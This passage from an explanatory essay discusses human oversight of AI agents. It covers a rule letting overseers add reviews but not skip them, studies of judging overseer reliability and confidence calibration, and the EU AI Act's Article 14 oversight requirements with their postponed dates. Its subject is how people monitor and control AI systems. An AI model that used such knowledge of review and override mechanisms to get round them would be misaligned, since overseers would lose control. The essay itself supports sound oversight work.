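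Companies can keep most of the benefit of overseers' knowing when they can predict an AI system by letting them add checks but not remove them. Any overseer could stop an agent because something seemed wrong, but could not exempt a high-stakes action from review because they felt sure it was safe. This rule requires an unnecessary review when an overseer is right that an action is safe, but it keeps an overconfident overseer from letting a disaster through by skipping review.

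A company could also give more freedom to overseers who have earned it, but it would need to know how often they are right, and the way they work may not show this. Sinha and Pandey tried to identify expert bookkeepers from their behaviour, using a score that rewarded a suitable working speed, few changes of mind and consistency. Among bookkeeper-client pairs with few changes of mind, one group's corrections survived 99.2% of the time, meaning that no other bookkeeper later reversed them. The other group's corrections survived only 5.2% of the time, yet its average behaviour score was higher (76.2 compared with 70.1).

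The worse group probably did less damage than these figures suggest. Across all bookkeepers, at least 98% of corrections survived, so this group can have made only about 2% of them. A correction also survives if nobody looks at it again. Survival was already near 99% in the first week, which left almost no room for it to rise with time on the job, yet Sinha and Pandey conclude from the lack of a rise that good judgement is a stable trait.

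Human judgement is still useful when people's confidence in it is accurate. In the income-guessing experiment by Ma and colleagues, when people disagreed with the AI, those with calibrated self-confidence more often followed whichever of the two was more confident. Their final answers were more accurate than the AI's, which were right 75% of the time. However, these people were judging their own guesses about income, not forecasts of what an AI would do. An overseer would first need a record of accurate confidence in forecasts of the AI.

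### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require human oversight of some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring or border control. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside it. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to

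- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour,
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output, and
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

The article requires oversight to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use, which allows rules based on stakes, and it sets one such rule itself. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The second check adds less than it seems to if both people find the same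 false match convincing.

Article 14 does not require anyone to record overseers' forecasts or measure how many failures they miss. Its remedy for overreliance is to make overseers aware of the risk, which may be too weak, as written warnings were in the experiments on judgements of learning. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. It also examines how hard the awareness requirement will be to enforce.

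The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these requirements, partly because technical standards were late. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.
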